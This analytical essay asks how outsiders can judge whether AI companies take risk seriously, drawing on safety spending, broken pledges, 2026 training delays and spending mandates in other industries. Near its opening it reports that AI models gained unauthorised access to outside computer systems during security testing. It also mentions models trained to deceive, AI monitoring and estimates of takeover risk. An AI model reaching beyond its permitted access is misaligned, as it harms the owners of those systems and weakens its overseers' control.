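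In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in incidents connected with security testing. Both companies spend money on safety, so critics could argue either that high spending did not prevent a poor outcome or that the companies had spent too little. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that its heavy investment in checking the environments where its models train may have prevented worse incidents, and that flaws in this work may have contributed to the ones that happened.

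All three readings fit the facts, because no one knows what the models would have done if the companies had spent half or twice as much. There were also only a few incidents, and the companies did not publish how much they spent on the precautions that failed.

Companies find more incidents when they look for them. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents of its own. A developer that spent nothing on monitoring might have had more incidents and reported none. A company that tests its models thousands of times also gives them more chances to misbehave than one that hardly tests them. Comparing the number of disclosed incidents with safety budgets could therefore make the more careful companies look worse.

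### How people choose their cases

Most of these cases became well known because of how they ended. A bank that spends $250 million on security and has an ordinary year rarely gets written about. This makes it easy to find examples for almost any view of safety spending.

Suppose 500 banks spend heavily on security and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, while another 500 spend little and each has a 10 percent chance. Over a year, about ten of the heavy spenders and 50 of the others will suffer a breach. A journalist could write ten true stories about expensive security that failed and 450 about banks that spent little and came to no harm. Someone who read only these stories might conclude that spending is useless, although in this example it cuts the risk by four-fifths.

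Accident investigations can overstate the role of budget cuts. Investigators who study a refinery after an explosion will look for cuts in its budget and usually find some, because most companies cut costs at some point. To learn how much the cuts mattered, they would also need to know how many refineries made similar cuts without an explosion.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found significant problems with process safety culture at all five of BP's American refineries, including complacency about serious risks. Only Texas City had a disaster of this size. The other four may have been lucky, or they may have been somewhat safer, as the Panel thought some of them were.

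Detailed investigations are poor evidence of how often something happens, but they are still good evidence that it can happen, and they can show what led to it. Investigators could trace the decisions that left Texas City with an open stack and too few operators, which a count of refineries and explosions would not have revealed.

### What ten clean years can show

When accidents are rare, even a record that nobody picked for its outcome is weak evidence of a company's risk. Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of a major accident each year and another has a 5 percent chance, with no change from year to year. The chance of getting through ten years without an accident is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is the yearly risk, which gives about 90 percent for the first company and 60 percent for the second.

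| Yearly risk | No accident in ten years | One accident | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% |

Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of a major accident each year and another has a 5 percent chance. Both will probably go ten years without one. An outsider who starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be either type should raise the probability that it is the safer one to only 60 percent after ten clean years. Reaching odds of ten to one would take 56 clean years. BP ran its Texas City refinery for eight years after the 2005 explosion without another like it, but that would happen about two times in three even with a yearly risk of 5 percent.

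A single accident is more informative, but not decisive. After one accident in ten years, the same outsider should think there is a 78 percent chance that the company is the more dangerous type. About one in eleven of the safer companies would have had the same record.

Combining the records of several companies makes it easier to distinguish low risk from high risk. If five companies each have a 1 percent risk of an accident per year, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them will have one in ten years, compared with 8 percent if the risk is 5 percent. But this calculation treats the companies' accidents as independent and their risks as constant. AI companies use similar methods, so a flaw at one may exist at the others. Each new generation of models can also change the risk, so ten years without an accident would be weak evidence about the risk from more capable models.

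Near misses and tests provide much more information than major accidents because they happen more often. No one could have worked out from Texas City's record of major explosions whether the danger rose between 2002 and 2004. But leaks rose from 399 to 607 a year, an increase far too large to be chance, although better reporting could explain some of it.

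## What a firm's spending says about its intentions

Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether an AI company is careful, so people also judge companies by what they spend, promise and give up. This conduct is evidence of concern about risk only if a company that didn't care would probably have acted differently.

### When spending is a credible signal

Economists call an action a credible signal of a quality if it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, a degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, because less able people find it harder to get one. Safety spending differs a little because a chip costs an indifferent firm as much as a concerned one. But only the concerned firm values preventing harm to outsiders, so the same safety programme is a smaller sacrifice for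 that firm.

Suppose a safety programme costs $80 million and brings any firm $50 million in reputation and sales. A firm that is concerned about safety also values the harm prevented at $40 million, so it funds the programme because the total benefit is $90 million. An indifferent firm doesn't fund it because it would lose $30 million. If both firms are about to sell shares to the public and the commercial benefit rises to $100 million, both will fund the programme, and an observer can no longer tell from this spending which firm is concerned about safety.

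### Other reasons to pay for safety

A firm that cared only about profit would still spend something on safety. Customers want an agent that doesn't delete their files, regulators can delay a model that looks dangerous, and courts can make a firm pay for damage. A scandal can also drive away customers and staff.

Recruitment may be an especially strong motive in AI, where a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may well work, but it also means that a rival can adopt the practice just to hire people. In *On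 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some applicants mention safety because Anthropic hires people who fit its culture, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much safety matters to recruits.

Even a slowdown can have a commercial motive. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that spending billions in a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

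### How far a reported share should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence of this kind is worth:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the firm is serious ÷ chance if it is not)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a firm is serious about risk. If 40 percent of serious firms and 20 percent of others report a safety share above 10 percent, such a report raises that probability to 67 percent. If other firms start imitating the serious ones, so that 35 percent of them report such a share, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

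| Serious firms that do it | Other firms that do it | Probability of being serious if the firm does it | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| 40% | 35% | 53% | 48% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

The last column matters most for critics who cite low spending. Even with little imitation, the absence of a high share lowers the probability that a firm is serious only from 50 to 43 percent, because most serious firms in the example don't report a high share either. The bottom row describes a rare sacrifice, such as giving up a large lead over competitors. Making one makes it very probable that a firm is serious, but not making one barely changes the probability.

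The starting odds matter too. Someone who gave the firm only a 20 percent chance of being serious should move to 33 percent after the report in the top row. Two reasonable people could therefore read the same published share and still disagree about the firm.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

A pledge to spend money is weaker evidence than the spending itself, because the firm's reputation benefits immediately, but the firm pays later, if at all. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to study how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

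Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI's safety team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly reviews of compute budgets, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

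OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, who had complained that the team was sometimes struggling for compute. They thanked him and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also described relying more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither defended nor withdrew the 20 percent pledge.

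The wording was open to dispute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and gave several possible readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

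The team could therefore have been entitled to anywhere from 1 to 20 units in its first year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given it almost nothing and still claimed to be on schedule until it closed the team. OpenAI also made the pledge to a problem rather than to a named team, so it could argue that other teams' work counted.

The base was also smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" limited it to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute started at 100 units and doubled every year, it would total 1,500 units over the four years. Full delivery would then be about 5 percent of that total on the most generous reading and about 1 percent on the other two.

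Kahn's sources were anonymous, and former colleagues of a disbanded team may have had grievances. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike supported part of it under his own name. Some of the people behind the pledge probably meant it in 2023 and then lost the argument over the budget. Sutskever, a cofounder and board member, helped lead the team, and the sources said it lost its only effective advocate when he left.

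A pledge is better evidence of a firm's intentions if breaking it would hurt the firm. OpenAI could have stated the total compute, published a yearly schedule and let an outsider check the chip-hours. A firm indifferent to safety would be more reluctant to make such a pledge, since it would have to deliver the compute or admit that it hadn't.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a longer test of voluntary commitments. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies faced public anger and the threat of new laws, and in 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada three years earlier. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its early years the programme required no outside audits and had no real penalties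 for members that ignored the codes.

In 2000, the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox evaluated the programme using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They compared several thousand plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for size and type of business. Members' plants improved no faster than those of other firms, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised plants' toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

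Emissions measure only part of safety, and Responsible Care may have led non-members to improve too, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its benefit. Still, a company could join without changing much, so membership was poor evidence that it cared about safety. The trade association later required outside certification, which at least made it harder to join without making changes.

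### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

Both companies did more than make promises in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company said new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman discussed the slowdown with Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and thezvi quotes Altman as saying, "We've shifted a lot of compute".

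OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of models and said the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and is not a share of the company's total compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI is absorbing the cost instead of charging customers for it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

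OpenAI acted after its models gained unauthorised access in July to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An indifferent company would also have reacted, if only to avoid lawsuits and a second scandal, so a two-week pause is weak evidence of concern. A long hold on the largest run is stronger evidence, because the company gives up more the longer it lasts, even after press coverage fades. The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure.

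Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next frontier Claude model. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company also stopped using newly trained frontier models for capability research during their first 14 days, and limited internal use of one model until the company had done more tests.

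Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, equal to over a quarter of the 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted across four companies. The latest group comes mainly from the teams that train and run frontier models and, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, includes senior technical leaders. A company indifferent to risk would be much less willing to give up the people who improve its models than 100 people it hardly needed. However, some of the transferred employees' work will serve Anthropic's own interests, because better security also protects its trade secrets.

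Critics have questioned whether the delay was a sacrifice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes one who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and called the result restraint. It also says the company's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October, as a step to protect the model from theft. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so Amodei is less likely to have invented the safety reason afterwards, though the disclosure doesn't rule out other reasons for the delay.

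Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors reward a company for slowing down, a company that is indifferent to risk will be willing to slow down too. But one day's share price is weak evidence that they do, particularly if the prospectus had already revealed most of the delay.

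Amodei had defended Anthropic's record a month earlier. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's argument that the company held back its Mythos models for four months. In the full reply, which thezvi reprints, Amodei says this probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, whose contrary evidence included deals for $500 billion of compute and the removal of a commitment to slow down unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't show that its models were safe enough. thezvi accepts that several of Amodei's examples involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in some of them.

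### Why a delay can cost more than a safety team

The sales a company loses by delaying a model don't appear in its safety budget, but they can be larger than any item in it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $3.8 billion every six weeks. If its next model would raise revenue by 10 percent, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $380 million in sales. That is slightly more than the rough estimate of $360 million for the compute that safety research used in that half-year, and nearly four times the yearly cost of 100 engineers at $1 million each.

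The true cost could be lower, because the company can use the idle chips for other work. Amodei says Anthropic has not paused smaller research projects, which will let it make up some of the delay, "but far from all". The cost could also be higher if customers leave for a rival. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a company's lead.

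Gan's main calculation can be used to compare a delay with a larger safety share. In it, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. If the lab doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute by cutting capability research from 50 to 45 percent, capability research slows by about 5 percent. Over two years, the lab loses a little more than five weeks of progress. Stopping all capability research for six weeks would therefore set the lab back further, although most published figures would show only the larger safety share.

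In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained the first version of Claude. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes how Amodei decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety first.

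However, the evidence about Amodei's intentions is what he expected to lose, not what Anthropic actually lost. He knew Claude might bring fame and fortune, but nobody in 2022 could be sure how popular chatbots would become. He probably expected to lose much less than billions of dollars, though still a large amount for a company of that size.

### Which safety measures did the firm refuse?

The measures a firm rejects put an upper limit on the weight it gives to harm, as in the model of a single firm, and those it accepts can suggest a lower limit. Suppose a firm considers four measures that would prevent harm only to other people. The third column gives the expected harm.

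| Measure | Cost to the firm | Harm prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second team of testers | $5 million | $50 million | Accepted |
| Monitoring of all internal use | $20 million | $80 million | Accepted |
| A three-week delay for more tests | $150 million | $300 million | Refused |
| A new secure data centre | $60 million | $40 million | Refused |

The firm paid $20 million to prevent $80 million of harm, so it seems to count a dollar of other people's losses as at least 25 cents of its own. It refused to pay $150 million to prevent $300 million of harm, so it counts that dollar as less than 50 cents. We can't learn anything from its refusal of the data centre, since even a firm that counted other people's losses in full would have refused it.

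Refusals are better evidence of a firm's concern than acceptances. The firm may have accepted the monitoring to please customers, in which case its concern could be well below 25 cents. But if it refused the delay even though delaying would also have brought commercial benefits, its concern must be even lower than the figures indicate.

A few such decisions in AI are public. OpenAI's executives rejected the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips, although Kahn doesn't say what the chips would have cost or achieved. Before July 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other work in which its models used tools. It now monitors much more of this work and has published the cost, so outsiders can ask other companies whether they monitor similar work and, if not, why.

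Anthropic's 14-day wait is also well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a long wait hurts a company much more if its rivals don't wait too. But it does show that Anthropic will not wait the remaining weeks alone.

### Britain's test of gross disproportion

British law has used a test of this kind for decades. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had interpreted similar words in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapse in a coal mine. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

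The test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. A guard rail that costs £3 million and would prevent £2 million of expected harm would fail an ordinary comparison, but the British test would probably require it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. The law sets no fixed multiple. The Health and Safety Executive, the main regulator, expects a larger multiple for greater dangers, and in its guidance it discusses figures of up to about 10. With a multiple of 3, the firm in the table would have to adopt both measures it refused.

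If a case reaches court, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Inability to pay is no excuse, and the share of its budget that goes to safety doesn't matter. A company that spends 1 percent may comply if no worthwhile measure remains, while one that spends 20 percent may break the law by refusing to install an inexpensive safety guard. The court also considers the time a measure would take, so it can take into account delays that no safety budget includes.

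To apply this approach to AI, a company would have to record the measures that staff and outside evaluators proposed, the cost of each, and the reasons for each decision. It would need to do this when it made the decisions, because any refused measure can look obviously worthwhile after an accident. The hardest part would be estimating how much risk each measure removes. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by one in 100,000 would be worth more than $30 billion. If people accepted that a measure reduced the risk by that much, almost any measure would be worth its cost, so companies and critics would mostly argue about whether it had any effect.

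British regulators often avoid such calculations by first asking whether an employer follows established good practice. AI has fewer settled practices, but a safeguard that one leading company already uses is clearly possible, and a rival that refuses to use it should have to explain why.

Someone independent would also need to see the refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, although thezvi says the companies have not fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even full access might not be enough, because managers who know outsiders will read the list of refusals can discourage staff from proposing anything expensive. Evaluators would therefore also need to ask the safety staff what they would have proposed if they had thought anyone would agree to it.

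## What happens when a ratio becomes a requirement

Compliance with British safety law depends on which safety measures an employer refused to take, whatever share of its budget goes to safety. Other governments have required firms to spend a fixed share on a socially useful purpose, and some people now want such a rule for AI safety. These rules can raise spending, but they also change what the share is evidence of.

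The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. As long as nobody rewards or punishes a company for its safety share, the share may be some evidence of how careful the company is. Once a low share carries a penalty, the company will look for the cheapest way to raise the share.

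Take the earlier example of a company with 5 units of pure safety work, 20 of dual-purpose work and 75 of pure capability work. Suppose it reports a safety share of 5 percent and a new law requires 15. It could move 10 units from capability to safety, which would slow its progress. It could relabel half of its dual-purpose work as safety, which would cost almost nothing. It could also pad its safety work by spending 10 units on projects that use a lot of chips and teach nobody anything. In all three cases it would report 15 percent.

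### China's work safety rule

The closest precedent for a required safety share is in China. The government first made coal companies set money aside for work safety in 2004, then extended the rule to fireworks and other dangerous industries in 2006 and to more industries in 2012 (Ma, Xu and Ma, 2023, *Research on the set-aside, use and administration for work safety expenses*). The current version, which the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Emergency Management issued in 2022, covers 12 groups of industries (*关于印发《企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法》的通知*).

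A coal company must set aside 50 yuan (about $7) per tonne from mines prone to sudden bursts of gas or rock. The rate is 30 yuan for mines with certain other serious hazards, such as coal that easily catches fire. It is 15 yuan for other underground mines and 5 yuan for open pits. Oil producers set aside 20 yuan per tonne of crude. Builders set aside 1.5 to 3.5 percent of the construction cost, depending on the type of project, and transport companies set aside 1 or 1.5 percent of the previous year's revenue.

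Companies that make or store dangerous goods set aside 4.5 percent of the first 10 million yuan of revenue, 2.25 percent of the next 90 million, 0.55 percent of the next 900 million and 0.2 percent of anything above 1 billion.

| Yearly revenue (yuan) | Amount set aside (yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 450,000 | 4.5% |
| 100 million | 2.5 million | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 7.4 million | 0.74% |
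| 10 billion | 25.4 million | 0.25% |

The smallest company in the table has a required share 18 times that of the largest. This would make sense if much of the safety work costs about the same at any size, as in the earlier example of knowledge that a large firm can reuse. The coal rates also rise tenfold with the danger. China therefore doesn't require the same safety share of every firm, or even of every firm in one industry.

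The company keeps the money but must account for it separately. It can spend it on protective equipment, monitoring, rescue teams, training, inspections, safety insurance and rewards for workers who report hazards, among other things. Two exclusions make it harder to relabel other spending as safety spending. The company can't use the money for safety equipment that the law already requires it to build into a new plant, so it can't count that spending twice. It also can't use the money for its own employees' pay, because it could then meet much of the requirement by giving existing staff new job titles.

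The rule against counting pay excludes spending on people whose work may matter more than equipment. Ma and colleagues note that even the salaries of full-time safety managers don't count. A similar rule for AI would exclude the pay of all 373 safety workers Glass.ai counted.

The ministries also tried to discourage wasteful spending. Unspent money carries over to the next year, and a company stops setting money aside once its balance reaches three times the previous year's required amount. If it spends less than 60 percent of the required amount in a year, it must send the authorities a written explanation after its board or shareholders have considered it. A company with few hazards left to fix can therefore legally leave money unspent instead of buying things it doesn't need.

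### Compliance and accidents in China

There seems to be no published national figure for how many companies comply. Ma and colleagues think some inevitably don't, especially small and medium-sized ones whose owners see a cost without an immediate return. They also blame weak penalties and a lack of communication between safety and finance departments. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. In their own example, a chemical company with revenue of 1.2 billion yuan should set aside 7.8 million yuan, but a misplaced decimal point brings their total to 3.4 million.

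Officials have had similar concerns. In 2017 China's State Administration of Work Safety ordered a national survey of how companies set aside and used the money. Before the 2022 revision, the ministries wrote in a draft circulated by Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department that builders were still bidding too low and squeezing safety money in disguised ways. In June 2026, twenty-two years after the first rule for coal, the Ministry of Emergency Management proposed enforcing the rates more strictly and improving the "negative list", according to LexisNexis China's *MEM Proposes Measures to Strengthen Management of Work Safety Expenditures by Enterprises* (2026).

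According to official figures, Chinese workplaces have become much safer. Deaths in coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year in the early 2020s. The news site Huanqiu reports that deaths in all work accidents fell below 20,000 for the first time in 2024 and dropped another 7.7 percent in 2025. Mining deaths fell 6.1 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025).

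The spending rule may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. The government also closed thousands of small, dangerous mines during these years, and the remaining mines bought better machines. Because the rule applied to coal companies across the country, there was no obvious comparison group. *Analysis on safety economy profit in coal enterprises* (Wang, 2007) compared safety spending per tonne with accidents and deaths at coal companies in Henan province and found a range in which spending was clearly worthwhile. But this is a correlation from one province, and accidents may have influenced spending as well as the reverse.

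The official figures may also overstate the decline. Yang, Krul and Sims point out that many accidents in Chinese mining go unreported or are covered up. The real decline is probably still large, since hiding thousands of deaths a year would be difficult.

Enforcement seems to matter a lot. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that workers at politically connected Chinese firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at other firms. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. The required spending rates don't depend on a firm's connections, so a spending rule alone can't explain or close this gap.

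Targeting deaths instead of spending wouldn't avoid Goodhart's law either. In a 2017 paper, Fisman and Wang studied ceilings on accidental deaths that China's central government set for each province from 2004, with officials' promotions at stake. Reported death totals were often just below the ceilings and much less often just above them, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers. However, deaths also fell more in provinces that passed the incentive on to city officials, so some of the improvement may have been real.

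### South Korea's construction budgets

South Korea has a similar rule for builders. Ma and colleagues report that the safety budget of a general construction project must be at least 1.86 percent of its material and labour costs, and that the builder must spend more than half of that budget before the project is 70 percent complete. Asia Business Daily's *Safety Management Expenses at Construction Sites Not Properly Used* (2020) reports 5,123 violations in three years.

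Inspectors found 766 companies that had misused more than 10 million won (roughly $9,000) of safety money or failed to keep detailed records of it. About 90 percent of them had had an accident at the site. Inspectors mainly visited sites where an accident had already happened, so this figure does not show that misusing safety money causes accidents. The true number of violations could be much higher, and no one knows how common they are at sites without accidents.

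Even when builders spend the money on permitted items, they can spend it at the wrong time. *Towards Effective Safety Cost Budgeting for Apartment Construction*, a 2021 study by Yang, Kim and Go, found that builders did not match their safety spending to the risk of accidents, and spent much of the money near the beginning or end of a project. A builder could therefore meet the 1.86 percent requirement but give workers little protection during the most dangerous months.

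### Chinese tax breaks for research

The best measurement of relabelling comes from a Chinese tax break that lets approved high-technology firms pay 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent. From 2008, a firm had to spend at least 6 percent of its sales on R&D to qualify if its sales were below 50 million yuan, 4 percent if they were between 50 million and 200 million, and 3 percent if they were higher. It also had to meet other conditions, such as employing enough technical staff.

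Suppose a firm has sales of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million, and spends 3.9 percent of sales on R&D. Spending another 100,000 yuan on R&D would bring it to 4 percent and, if it met the other conditions, save it 1 million yuan in tax. It would save the same amount by relabeling 100,000 yuan of ordinary office costs as research.

In 2021 the economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu found in tax records that far more firms than expected reported R&D shares at or just above the thresholds, a pattern called bunching. Chinese accounts put R&D within administrative expenses, so the economists also looked at the rest of that category. Those other expenses dropped abruptly at the same thresholds, as they would if firms had moved ordinary costs into R&D. The economists estimated that about 24 percent of reported R&D was relabelled.

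That estimate depends on a model of how firms weigh the tax saving against the cost of cheating, so the true figure could be somewhat different. It implies that most of the reported R&D was real, and the economists found that real R&D made firms more productive, so the policy still had some benefit even though relabelling made it more expensive for the government.

### American health insurers

Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums from individuals and small employers, and at least 85 percent of premiums from large employers, on medical care and improving its quality. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. Congress wanted to limit how much of each premium went to profits and administration.

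Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $75 million in claims. To meet a requirement that 80 percent of premiums go to claims, it can refund about $5 million or let claims rise to $80 million. Either way it keeps about $20 million. Letting claims rise may be easier, since the insurer can bargain less hard with hospitals and question fewer bills. Higher claims also justify higher premiums in later years, which increases the amount the insurer can keep.

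In 2019 the economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone reported that insurers had done much the same. The further an insurer was below the required share when the rule took effect, the more its claims costs rose, almost one for one. The rule raised claims by about 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, while premiums did not change. Patients may have received some extra care for this money, but customers did not get the cheaper insurance that Congress intended.

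Insurers had to report actual payments to hospitals, so an auditor who checked the receipts would have found nothing wrong. An AI company could likewise meet a minimum safety share without mislabelling any spending. It could run the same tests 1,000 times when 50 would do, or stop trying to make its safety experiments efficient.

### India's 2 percent rule

India requires large or profitable companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over the past three years on social causes such as education and health. The rule took effect in 2014. At first a company could spend less if it explained why, but since 2021 it has had to transfer unspent money to approved funds or projects and can face fines if it doesn't.

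Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna, two law professors, found in 2018 that the rule had raised social spending overall. Companies that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, but large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent cut back. Some companies seem to have treated the government's intended minimum as the right amount.

A required minimum ratio can raise or lower total safety spending, depending on where companies start. If five companies of equal size spend 1 percent and another five spend 4 percent, the average is 2.5 percent. If the minimum is 2 percent and they all move to it, the average falls to 2 percent, although every company now complies.

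One likely reason for the cuts is that giving no longer signals generosity once the law requires it. The accounting researchers Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri reported in 2023 that companies which had given voluntarily before the law gave less after it and spent more on advertising, apparently to regain the reputation that giving had earned them. An AI company that spends more on safety than its rivals, partly to attract staff and customers, could make the same choice if a law set a minimum below what it already spends.

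### A minimum share of compute for AI safety

The most detailed proposal of this kind for AI is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. It suggests that the US government require leading AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. This would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, a safety-to-capability ratio of at least 5 to 1.

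The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, not far from what Anthropic may already do, since 6 percent of its research compute was roughly 4 percent of all its compute on the earlier estimate. The government would raise the minimum towards 25 percent only once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

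The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because most research is a mixture of the two and the companies know far more about it than regulators do. It therefore proposes that companies publish the results and code from all work done with the compute set aside for safety, with limited exceptions for secrets such as a model's design. Auditors with full access to the records would decide on further exceptions. The idea came from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who led the work on models deliberately trained to deceive.

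The publication requirement is meant to replace the safety label. If a company used this compute for capability research, it would bear the whole cost and its rivals would get the results for free. Suppose a $10 million experiment would bring the company $30 million if it kept the results secret, but only $5 million if it had to publish them. The company would want to run it in secret or not at all.

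This argument is weaker than it looks once the minimum is binding, because the company has to use the compute for published work anyway. A company that doesn't care about safety will choose a published capability experiment that earns it $5 million over a published safety experiment that earns it nothing. Publication therefore reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. The AI Futures Project seems to accept this. In its forecasts, it assumes that safety compute advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research would, which doubles the effective amount. It starts at 5 percent because it expects little harm even if companies effectively use all of it for capability.

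The AI Futures Project also admits that publication could make safety research worse. A company might keep its most advanced code and methods out of any experiment it had to publish, so its researchers would study systems less like the ones that might be dangerous. Requiring more complete publication would make the rule easier to enforce but may make the research less relevant. Auditors could instead confirm that the work is about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using the results in its best models, but this would again require someone to decide what counts as safety work.

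Another objection from the AI Futures Project applies to any fixed share. Most of the extra time would come while AI systems are still relatively weak, but the project thinks time is most valuable later, when the risks are larger and AI could help with safety research. A fixed share also gives a company no reason to withdraw a model it has caught misbehaving or to choose a safer but less efficient design.

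For these reasons, the AI Futures Project would ideally cap each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, perhaps at around 1 percent a month for an irreversible AI takeover. But such estimates depend on judgement, so companies could pressure the assessors, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The share of compute used for safety is a worse measure of risk but harder to manipulate. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out a minimum share of 5 to 20 percent now, while officials and companies work out the details.

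### Checking the figures

A minimum safety share is useful only if the records behind it are reliable. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon, for example through human audits and software records that are hard to falsify. But the allocation it mentions is between training models and running them. A safety experiment can use the same chips in the same way as any other training run, so checking a safety share requires someone to look at what the work is for.

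The job log that Dean and Larsen propose would give auditors the code and data behind each research job. If an AI agent started the job, the record would identify that agent, so auditors could trace a chain of work back to its source. For each use of a model, the company would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results fed into training. The company would also keep the text unless the customer had paid for a service that doesn't store it.

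The company would publish an estimated error rate with its totals, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose these figures through channels where a false statement has legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, then moving to financial reports. They expect this to encourage companies to check their own figures, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying.

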